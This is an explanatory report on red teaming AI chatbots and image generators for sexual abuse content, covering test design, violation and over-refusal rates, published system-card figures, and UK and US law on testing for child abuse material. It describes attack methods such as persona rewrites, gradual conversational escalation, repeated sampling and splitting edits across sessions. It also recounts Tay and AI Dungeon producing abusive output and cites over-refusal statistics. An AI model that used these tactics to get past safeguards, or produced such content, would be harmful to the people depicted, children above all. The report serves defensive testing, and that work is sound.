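# Red teaming for sexual and abusive content before AI products launch: how it is done and whether it prevents misuse

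## What abuse testing before release is, and what it is asked to prevent

Abuse testing checks, before release, whether an AI product will produce sexual or abusive content or help users create it. People or automated programs send a chatbot or an image or video generator the kinds of requests that a malicious or careless user might send. They record the responses so that the company can fix the weaknesses they reveal. This is a form of red teaming, which means structured attempts to make a system fail by acting as its adversary. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, noted that every major model developer already claimed to do red teaming of some kind.

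The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, with teams that attacked classified systems to find weaknesses before a real intruder did. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mostly to look for conventional security holes. By 2025 the team was also testing for harmful content, including child abuse content (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025).

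Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming originally meant questioning a plan before anyone had committed to it, and that AI companies have narrowed it to attacking a model that already exists. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no agreement on what the practice includes. They thought it might well be useful in private, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

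### What it is not

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts so that the scores are comparable. Ofcom describes an early one from the industry group ML Commons, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, including child sexual exploitation. A red team instead writes prompts for the specific product it is testing and adapts them when the product's safeguards start to fail. It can therefore find failures that nobody anticipated, but its results are hard to compare across companies. The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Automated tools now generate red-team prompts in bulk, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic's view of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation.

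In a written risk assessment, staff list what could go wrong and rate each risk, without needing to use the product. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but a wrong guess goes uncorrected until somebody tries the product. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that the written assessments behind Grok's image tools had missed or underrated key risks, according to Jasmine Samra (2026) of the law firm Gowling WLG.

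Moderation starts after launch, with user reports, spot checks of live output and account bans. It deals with real misuse, which no test can do, but only after the misuse has happened. Removing the account that made a fake nude picture of someone does little for her if her classmates are already sharing it, and this is the main argument for testing before launch.

### The harms in question

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, including AI-generated ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One way to make NCII is nudification, in which a user supplies a photograph of a clothed person and software alters it to make the person appear nude or sexually exposed.

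Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that sexually depicts a child, whether a camera or an AI model produced it. Synthetic images can still harm real children. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes several ways this happens. Offenders adapt models to produce new images of past victims. They also sexualise innocent photographs to blackmail the children in them. The added volume of material makes it harder for police to find children who are being abused now.

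Text can do harm too. A user may get a model to write sexual stories about children, as happened in AI Dungeon, a case described below. A chatbot may also carry on a sexual conversation with a user who is a child, who is then the victim. Tests built around pictures would miss both. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from an industry body, sets a scope broad enough to include both, covering whether a system can "generate, transform, describe, facilitate, or fail to block" harmful content or behaviour.

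### The parts of a product that can fail

The product the public uses is a model with other software around it. The model may or may not have learned to refuse abusive requests. A request filter checks the user's words and any uploaded picture before generation begins. An output classifier, a program that sorts content into permitted and forbidden, checks the result before the user sees it. The account system stores what the company knows about the user, such as age and past behaviour, and lets the company suspend users. These are all safeguards, meaning measures that reduce misuse, and each can fail while the others work.

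A product's features can also enable abuse. Photo upload makes nudification possible in an image generator, and a button for public posting can turn a private picture into harassment. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted both pictures and text and found its image input much easier to subvert than its text input, so testing only text would have underestimated the risk. OpenAI's safety checks for its video app Sora 2 cover prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and users' comments. Features that don't use AI can enable abuse too. Marketplace (2021) reported that a new function in the office messaging service Slack let anyone with a person's email address send them an invitation with a harassing message attached. Slack promptly removed custom messages from invitations.

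OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is a developer's published report on tests, risks and safeguards) shows roughly how the layers divide the work. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images and sorted the outcomes. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it tested.

| Test prompts | Harmless image | Blocked, no image shown | Forbidden image shown |
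|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

Across all categories combined, most hostile prompts produced a harmless picture. Sexual prompts rarely did, and nearly all the protection against them came from blocking. The published count does not separate requests the system stopped before drawing an image from images it drew and then withheld, so it doesn't directly measure what the model would produce without blocking. Still, the product would be very different if the blocking were left out.

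That is the main reason a model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another. It applies even more strongly to models whose files anyone can download. Kale and colleagues note that moderation is not feasible for these models and that users easily reverse their safety training.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model usually lacks information about that setting. They first named NCII as an exception to this argument, then corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model can't tell whether the person in a requested nude image consented to it, so it can refuse NCII reliably only by refusing all intimate imagery. Many developers accept that restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile. They do treat AI-generated CSAM as an exception, because it is wrong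 however it is used. They also point out that a company can judge an account with hundreds of requests far more easily than a single request.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of its deployment, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. That seems right for sexual abuse, because every layer should refuse CSAM but the model can hardly determine consent or age alone. Testing the model without the product around it leaves out much of what determines the outcome.

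### When misuse is foreseeable

Foreseeable misuse is harmful use that a competent company could have predicted before launch from the product's abilities and from earlier incidents. It is unfair to blame a company for failing to test for misuse nobody could have imagined. Legal tests have their own wording, but in practice foreseeability depends on whether people already want to do the harmful thing, whether something like it has happened before, and whether the product plainly can do it.

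Demand for sexual images is well documented. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and they describe "nudifying" apps designed to remove clothing from photographs. It is harder to tell what a model is able to produce, because models combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained an image model on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people in glasses. The model could then draw blonde people in glasses, though it had never seen a picture of one. By the same logic, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce sexual images of children, even if its training data contained no abuse material.

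The best-known early incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours, Fortune (2016) reported, pranksters had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before release. Its executive Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* records the response of the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, that the developers should have seen it coming. Lee and Quinn can both be right, because the specific attack may have been hard to predict even though it was easy to predict that Twitter users would try to corrupt a bot that learned from them. A company can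 usually foresee the kind of misuse, but it has to test to find the specific ways people could carry it out.

Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, turned this into a general proposal in *Abusability Testing* (Soltani, 2019), a talk at a security conference that January. According to SoS-VO's *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*, a notice on a site for security researchers, he wanted companies to examine how people might use a product to do harm, deliberately or not, as seriously as they already treated security holes. The concept also appears in Web Directions' *Design Leaders 2019* (2019), a conference programme that credits it to Dan Brown, and the hacker convention DEF CON (2020) held a workshop on it the next year.

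Eleven months after Soltani's talk, a Utah startup called Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which an OpenAI language model continued whatever story the player typed. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes what followed. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month. Within days of the launch, a founder acknowledged on Reddit that it was producing sexual content that made players uncomfortable, and in the early months players posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. In July 2020 Latitude moved to a much stronger OpenAI model. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for sexual content, but not Latitude. By OpenAI's account, it discovered only in April 2021, through a new monitoring system, that players were generating sexual stories about children, and it demanded immediate action.

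The misuse was clearly foreseeable by the time of the 2020 upgrade, because public posts in the game's own forums already showed demand for it, earlier instances of it and the ability to carry it out.

### Finding, acting, holding

A test prevents abuse only if the testers find the failure, the company acts on it, and the fix holds under real use. Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay but failed at the first step, because it missed the route that users later exploited. In AI Dungeon, unpaid players found the failure, but for more than a year Latitude acted on it only in part, by banning some players and offering an optional "safe mode".

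When Latitude did act decisively, its fix did not solve the problem. In late April 2021 it rushed out a filter that triggered warnings on phrases as innocent as "8-year-old laptop". AI Dungeon's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, acknowledges that automatic bans hit players who had done nothing wrong, and that both the data Latitude had used to adapt the model and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material. So even after Latitude cleaned its own data and retrained, the game kept writing unsafe content into players' stories, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written.

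Large companies often split these jobs between departments. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that product teams have the resources to fix them. This arrangement is reasonable, but it means that a correct finding may never lead to a fix. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for tracking problems, fixing them and checking the fixes. *Reality Check* (2025) also recommends repeated rounds of testing, because an update can weaken a working safeguard without anyone noticing.

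Losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that testers find 90% of the serious failures, the company fixes 90% of those, and 90% of the fixes still work once people use the product. Although each stage is 90% effective, only about 73% of the serious failures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) are eliminated, and more than a quarter remain in the released product.

No amount of care can eliminate the remaining misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone can always misuse a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow a more modest aim from computer security, which is to make an attack more trouble than it is worth to the attacker. This aim is useful against sexual abuse because many of the people who misuse products this way are not determined attackers. Some are children making sexual pictures of their classmates, and a product that refuses the obvious request and the next few after it may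 well stop them.

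## How a test is run, from abuse scenario to failure rate

A company can measure whether its product refuses an obvious abusive request and the next few after it. In a hypothetical example, a company has built an app that edits uploaded photographs according to typed instructions. Before launch, it wants to know how easily someone could use the app for nudification and how often the app would wrongly refuse other customers.

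### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test starts with a written policy, because testers can't call an output a failure until somebody has decided what the product must not produce. An explicit nude of a real person is an easy case. Swimwear is harder, since one user may want to see herself in a bikini before buying it and another may want to see a colleague in one. If the policy leaves such cases open, two people labelling the same picture will disagree, and the failure rate will depend on who labelled it.

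Majumdar and colleagues would have a company do this at the start of a project, while people are still asking whether the project needs AI. They want the planners to state what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". By setting a policy early, a company can also find that a feature isn't worth its risk. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it barred users from editing uploaded photographs of children, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

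A test measures only whether the product follows the policy. If the policy permits something harmful, a product that does it will still pass. This problem comes up again with the rules Meta wrote for its chatbots.

Next, the testers list who might abuse the product, whom they would hurt and how. For each abusive request, they also write a legitimate one that closely resembles it. The last two rows below would apply to a chatbot.

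| Scenario | Abusive request | Matched legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| A student has a classmate's photograph | Make her appear nude | Change the colour of her coat |
| A man has pictures of a former partner | Put her in a sexual scene | Put her in a holiday scene, clothed |
| An adult writes fiction with a chatbot | Write a sexual scene about a child | Write a scene in which a child tells a teacher about abuse |
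| A 13-year-old talks to a chatbot | Continue a sexual conversation | Answer her question about puberty |

None of these people needs technical skill. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often simpler than those in academic papers, so a team that plans only for skilled hackers will test for the wrong things.

The matched legitimate requests reveal safeguards that stop abuse by blocking too much. A filter that rejected every photograph of a young woman would stop the student in the first row and get a perfect score on a test with only abusive requests. AI Dungeon's 2021 filter would have failed within the first few legitimate requests.

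### Probing by hand and by program

In manual testing, a tester types a request, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Testers who have worked on child protection or image abuse know how offenders talk and what they want, and can recognise harmful outputs that look innocuous to an engineer. According to the Tech Coalition's guide, manual testing finds new routes of attack and subtle failures that automated testing may miss, but it covers few cases and its results usually can't be generalised. If a skilled tester finds 30 failures in a week, the developer knows of 30 things to fix but not how often the product fails.

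Automated testing usually starts from a set of seed prompts. One language model rewrites them in many ways, the product responds to each version, and a second model judges whether the response breaks the rules. The program keeps the rewrites that got rule-breaking responses and varies them further. Automated testing can repeat this thousands of times, in categories and languages that human testers don't know well, and it spares people from looking at much of the output. It is weaker at finding new kinds of attack.

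The failure rate depends heavily on which attacker the testers imagine. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a program rewrite prompts in the character of different people and sent them to GPT-4o, with 2,000 rewrites for each condition. The prompts covered general harms, not specifically sexual ones. Without any character, 11% of the prompts drew an unsafe response, compared with 28% for a "historical revisionist" and 13% for a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. Characters modelled on ordinary users succeeded less often, but they produced the most varied prompts when the program invented them as it went along.

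Automation also helps testers find failures that occur only some of the time. Image and text generators are partly random, so a persistent user may get forbidden content by repeating a request that failed at first. If a prompt produces a forbidden image on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss the problem. Running it 100 times automatically gives a 63% chance of getting the image at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 300 attempts raise the chance to 95%.

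In practice, each method informs the other. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI first tested internally to learn what the model could do and where to look for problems. It then let vetted outside testers try known tricks for getting round safeguards. Afterwards it turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable automated test, and added thousands of synthetic conversations to cover each part of its policy. With all safeguards on, the system produced forbidden erotic images for 2.1% of the human-written examples and 0.8% of the synthetic ones. Each rate is based on no more than about eight failures, so the gap is uncertain, but it is consistent with people writing harder tests. OpenAI emphasised that the human and automated results were broadly similar, which it took as a sign that its policies worked consistently.

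### Conversations, photographs and harmless-looking pieces

A test made of single prompts will miss abuse that builds up over a conversation. A user may start a romantic story with a chatbot and make it more explicit so gradually that a filter checking one message at a time finds nothing to block. The tester therefore has to run the whole conversation and judge where it ends up. Failures also have to be counted per conversation. If 10 of 100 test conversations, each 30 messages long, contain one forbidden output, the failure rate is 10% per conversation but only 0.33% per message. Both figures are correct, but a company that published only the second would make its product look much safer.

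A harmless instruction can become abusive when it comes with an uploaded photograph. "Make the clothes smaller" is unremarkable for a drawing of a teddy bear but can be abusive for a photograph of a person. OpenAI's safeguards for Images 2.5 therefore include a check that analyses the photograph and the request together. To test such edits properly, a team needs photographs of many kinds of people who have agreed to this use, because a successful nudification test on a stranger's photograph would itself create NCII.

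Age is particularly hard to judge. To enforce its ban on editing pictures of children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts realistic photographs into adults and children, and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. The classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 children, missing about 33, but only 78% of the 919 adults. OpenAI had set it to label doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own pictures.

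Some abuse consists of requests that are each acceptable alone. A person might make a photograph slightly more revealing with each edit, or spread the pieces of a task over several sessions. Testers should compare the final picture with the original photograph, because each edit may change little. They should also run a whole series of requests from one account and check whether the product detects the pattern, since the account's history may be the only evidence of what the user is doing. The Tech Coalition recommends testing such multi-step interactions and testing in several languages, but Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing still takes place in English.

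### Labelling the outputs and fixing what failed

Thousands of outputs need labels, and companies increasingly use another model to label them. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), an automated grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI used the consensus. Repetition reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the attacks, respond to them and judge the responses, so any blind spot in the model could have affected all three steps.

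Small labelling errors matter more as products improve. Suppose a product really fails on 0.5% of abusive requests, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. The measured failure rate will be about 1.5%, and two thirds of the flagged outputs will be false alarms. A grader that misses real failures makes the product look safer than it is. People therefore need to check a sample of the labels, including some of the outputs the grader passed.

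The testers then grade the failures by severity. A picture of an imaginary adult in underwear and an explicit nude of a recognisable classmate may both break the policy, but the second should count as more severe. The Tech Coalition asks for a consistent way to distinguish types and levels of harm, and for enough tests to tell a systematic weakness from a rare failure. The severity and frequency of a failure both affect what the company fixes first.

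The repair can go into any layer of the product, and OpenAI's April card shows how two of these layers overlap. In the ordinary mode of Images 2.0, hostile prompts led the model to generate 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the policy. The check on finished images caught 598 of the 685. The check on prompts would have caught 529, but only 60 of those were images the other check missed. Together, the two checks would have missed 27. A second filter adds much less than its own catch rate suggests if it mostly catches what the first one does.

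OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which it had trained the model to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture. In that mode, 6.7% of the images broke the policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. But the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images, 87.5% compared with 96.1%, so the final failure rates were almost identical, at 0.8% and 0.9%. The large improvement in the model therefore made little difference to what would reach users, though it would matter a lot if the filters failed.

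After a repair, the team reruns the failed requests along with new variations, in case the filter only catches the old wording. It also reruns the legitimate requests, because a repair often blocks too much. The old failures then become regression tests, which the company runs after every change to check that solved problems haven't returned. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends the same for medical software, because a supplier can update its model and change the product's behaviour even if the company hasn't changed its own code. This reason applies to any company that rents someone else's model.

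Regression tests don't find new failures, and attackers change their methods. The Tech Coalition cautions against relying only on static prompts and suggests adding the tactics that moderators see after launch.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

The results of a cycle come down to two fractions:

**Violation rate** = abusive test requests that get forbidden content ÷ all abusive test requests

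**Over-refusal rate** = legitimate test requests that the product wrongly refuses ÷ all legitimate test requests

Suppose testers send the photo app 1,000 abusive requests, and 40 succeed. They also send 1,000 legitimate requests, and the app refuses 60. The company then tries a stricter filter.

| | Abusive requests that succeed | Violation rate | Legitimate requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
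|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Stricter filter | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

Comparing filters requires both the violation rate and the over-refusal rate, because a better safeguard lowers one without raising the other. The stricter filter is four times as good on violation rate alone, but an app could score 0% on that measure by refusing everything, which would make it useless, or get a perfect over-refusal rate by refusing nothing. Making a filter more or less sensitive usually improves one rate and worsens the other.

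In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o on material from outside testers, filters on prompts and images resulted in a violation rate of 4.5% and an over-refusal rate of 5.9% across all categories of harm. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, the violation rate fell to 2.9% and the over-refusal rate rose to 14.4%. For erotic content, the same change reduced violations from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised over-refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%.

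Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how common each kind of request is. If 1,000 of every million requests to the photo app were abusive and the test rates held, the stricter filter would stop 30 more abusive pictures and refuse about 90,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 3,000 for each additional abusive picture stopped.

They probably wouldn't hold, though, because testers choose legitimate requests that come close to breaking the rules, and most customers' requests don't. When OpenAI ran GPT-4o on prompts meant to reflect real use, the over-refusal rate was only 0.7%. The violation rate on those prompts was 6.8%, higher than on the outside testers' deliberately hostile material, and OpenAI didn't explain why. Both rates depend on the prompts used as well as on the product.

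A customer whom the photo app wrongly refuses loses a picture, while the victim of a fake nude may live with it for years, so a company should accept many wrong refusals to prevent one fake nude. The tradeoff is harder for a chatbot because some of the people it wrongly refuses are children asking about their bodies or trying to report abuse.

Over-refusal can be erratic as well. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a prompt about a woman eating pizza produced a picture once and was then blocked as "sexual". In another forum post, *API Issue*, a user complained that OpenAI's interface for developers rejected image requests that ChatGPT accepted. Two complaints don't show how common this is, but they are good reasons to repeat the legitimate requests too, and to test every channel through which people reach the model.

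### What the makers of image generators publish

The best published account of these measures for sexual images is OpenAI's from March 2025, the oldest of the four compared here. OpenAI gave both rates for erotic content, with sample sizes, and said which prompts came from people and which from a program. Its two cards from 2026 omit the over-refusal rate. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) lists human red teaming, automated evaluations and checks by staff outside the development team. It compares the model's picture quality with that of five other models but gives no safety results for sexual content.

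| Product and date | Violation rate, sexual content | Over-refusal rate | Test size | Source of prompts | Severity grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | 2.1% (human), 0.8% (synthetic) | 11.6%, 14.1% | 364 and 927 | Outside testers; a program | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | None | None | None | None | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | None (0.9% for all harms) | None | 3,112 images | "Challenging prompts" by OpenAI | None |
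| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | 0.52% (Sunburst), 1.04% (Flare) | None | None | "Challenging prompts" by OpenAI | None |

OpenAI's September figures suggest that the new models are not obviously worse than the older Images 2.0, which had a failure rate of 2.07% on the same sexual prompts. They are too weak to show that Sunburst is four times safer. The smallest test set that could produce all three percentages is 193 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. If the set was that size, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in forbidden images shown to users is statistically significant.

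The missing severity grades are just as limiting, because the single failure could be a mildly suggestive picture of an invented adult or an explicit one of a real woman. The card also doesn't separate requests about real people from others in the sexual category, so readers can't find a failure rate for NCII.

Changing the test can also change the measured failure rate for the same product. In April, OpenAI reported that 0.9% of hostile attempts on Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode produced a forbidden image. In September, it reported 1.64% for the same product. Even within the April card, the 27 missed images are 0.9% of all images generated but 3.9% of those that broke the policy. In the September card, OpenAI warned that its findings apply only to a fixed test set and to the safeguards as it had configured them.

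Outside tests give a wider range of results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including two image generators. It reports "safe rates" of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the public benchmark T2ISafety. These rates are not specific to sexual content, and both models did especially badly on violent and disturbing pictures. Google's 52% is also not comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts, rules and graders were all different.

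Severity matters because two products with the same violation rate could do very different amounts of harm. In the same evaluation, Nano Banana Pro tended to soften a harmful request and produce a milder image. Seedream tended either to block a request completely or, if the request got past its filters, to produce something highly toxic or disturbing.

### Does "red teaming" name a standard?

A year after the survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming, a complaint researchers have made for years. A company can therefore truthfully say that it red-teamed a product whether two employees spent an afternoon on it or fifty specialists spent three months. Google's card lists sensible activities but doesn't show how much testing took place or what it found.

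Zhou's framework specifies which kinds of test each category of risk requires. "Harmful advice", for example, requires a set of requests that the product must refuse. An auditor can then at least see which risks have no tests. The framework was designed for medical software, but testers can easily apply the same method to a list of abuse scenarios.

The Tech Coalition replies that the quality of the process matters more than any score. Its guide notes that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million, and that a company may report more failures because it has become better at finding them. If the public and regulators reward the lowest count, companies will have a reason to test less rigorously. This argument is correct, as the results with different simulated attackers suggest, though it also suits an industry body because it discourages outsiders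 from comparing its industry's products. The guide also asks readers to treat missing context as a limit on what a result can support, and the 2026 cards from OpenAI and Google omit much of that context for sexual content.

Companies could fix much of this without agreeing on a single method. They could publish both rates, the number and origin of the prompts, a breakdown by severity and a separate figure for real people, none of which would help an attacker. To make the rates comparable, they would also need a shared set of requests and shared rules for grading the results. Someone would have to keep the set private and update it, or companies would tune their filters to those exact requests. Counting forbidden outputs would still not work for child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts what testers may generate or possess.

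## Testing for child sexual abuse material without making any

Testers ordinarily check for abuse by trying to get the product to make forbidden content. Testers who generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way would commit the crime they were trying to prevent, and their company would possess the illegal image. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intent and even if the attempt fails.

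A company that wants to know whether its image generator could produce CSAM can seek legal permission to test it directly. Otherwise, it has to use a proxy test and infer the answer from legal content or the model's internal workings.

### The legal risk for American testers

US law on synthetic images is less absolute than that warning suggests. In 2002, in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children. Congress then passed a narrower statute, section 1466A, which covers computer-generated images only if they are also legally obscene, according to *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a guide by the law firm Traverse Legal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, similarly writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM, but not faked pornographic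 images of teenage girls.

A tester can't know before generating an image whether a court would find it obscene, or whether the child in it will resemble a real child. The company also may not be free to delete the image quietly, because federal law requires some online providers to report and preserve CSAM.

Stanford researchers have recommended a federal safe harbour, a rule that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after the Grok scandal. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law frightens companies away from testing because it doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.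 According to Newser's summary, she compared this to computer security, where the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

With a safe harbour, anyone caught with abusive images could claim to have been testing. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only approved organisations with secure facilities. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would give similar protection to approved cloud companies when they store CSAM for the police, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Another bill, from Senators Cornyn and Kim, concerns abuse material in AI training data. Neither bill is a safe harbour for people who test what a model can produce. In July 2026, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release about Suriyakumar's work, still described generating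 CSAM as illegal in the US for any purpose.

Releasing a model without testing it has legal risks too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) warns that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk. The paper is by a German group that includes a member of Bavaria's cybercrime prosecution office.

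### Authorised testers in the UK

British law already bans making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers could commit an offence if they inadvertently produced a criminal image. In November 2025 the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Foundation, as authorised testers. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the plan also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

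The scheme became law on 29 April 2026 as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but the Act itself did not authorise anyone to test. A UK government factsheet from May, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a power for ministers to permit relevant organisations to hold abusive image generators for purposes such as testing, but names no organisation that has permission. Until ministers make the regulations and choose the testers, companies are in much the same position as before.

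The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an image generator adapted to produce CSAM. That offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It has defences for the intelligence services, for Ofcom and for anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. An AI company might argue that its testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this as a defendant in a criminal trial, which few companies would risk.

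The British approach seems better than a general exemption, because the government can check testers before they start. Its weakness is that it permits testing without requiring it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners said at the time that the government needed to do more. A later section covers general duties to assess risk.

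### Testing the ingredients separately

Companies without permission can test for the abilities a model would need to combine. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, suggests checking whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including content showing a specific person, and separately whether it can produce pictures of children. Testers never ask for both at once. If the model does both readily and, like the one that drew blonde people in glasses, is good at combining things it learned separately, it may well be able to produce CSAM.

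The test is most informative when the model lacks one of the two abilities. A model that can't draw a naked adult probably can't draw a naked child. Almost any general-purpose image generator can draw children, so in practice the result depends on whether the model can produce adult content. If a company allows adult content, its model will always look capable of producing CSAM, and the test won't show whether the product's age checks would prevent it. Testers also can't multiply the two success rates to estimate how often the model would produce CSAM, because researchers don't yet know when or how well models combine abilities. Thorn says only that high rates on both "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM.

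Another proxy is text-only testing, in which testers send abusive requests to an image product's request filter with the image generator disconnected and count how many the filter stops. This takes few resources and makes no images, but it doesn't test anything after the filter. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, checking prompts alone would have missed more than a fifth of the forbidden images. A company can test the later safeguards on legal pictures, as OpenAI did when it ran its age classifier on ordinary photographs of children and adults. Good results on each part don't prove that the parts work together on child sexual abuse material.

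Testers can test a chatbot directly with text, because the harmful output is itself text. They can ask for sexual stories about children or for advice on grooming, or play a child in a sexual conversation. Meta ran child-exploitation tests on its chatbots, and this report covers the results and the company's response later. Section 1466A is about visual material, so the legal risk in the US is probably lower for text than for pictures. British testers have to be more careful, because possessing an item that contains advice on sexually abusing children is already an offence there, and a chatbot that failed the test could produce such advice.

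### What the Thorn commitments ask for

*Safety by Design* is also the basis of the industry's main voluntary commitments on this subject. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the companies that publicly committed to its principles in April 2024. Companies that make this commitment agree to stress-test models for CSAM throughout development, "within the bounds of law", and to use the findings to improve the next version. Each company decides how often to test, whether to use outsiders and whether to write new prompts or reuse old ones. The document sets no pass mark, so a company could keep the commitment with a very light test.

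*Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, Thorn's submission to the US standards agency NIST, describes an earlier, stricter draft. If a test request produced abusive content, the next version of the model had to be unable to produce that content from the same request. In the final text, it need only be "less able" to do so. The draft also required developers of both open and closed models to keep pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. In the final text, this applies only to developers of open models, as a "best effort". The first change is defensible because no developer can prove that a model has completely lost an ability. The second is harder to justify because closed models can also combine the two kinds of content, although their developers can add filters.

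The draft also advised platforms that host other people's models to assess each model before hosting it and never to host one optimised to produce CSAM. If a model can produce CSAM but wasn't built for it, the draft said the platform should wait for a fix or let people use the model on the platform but not download it.

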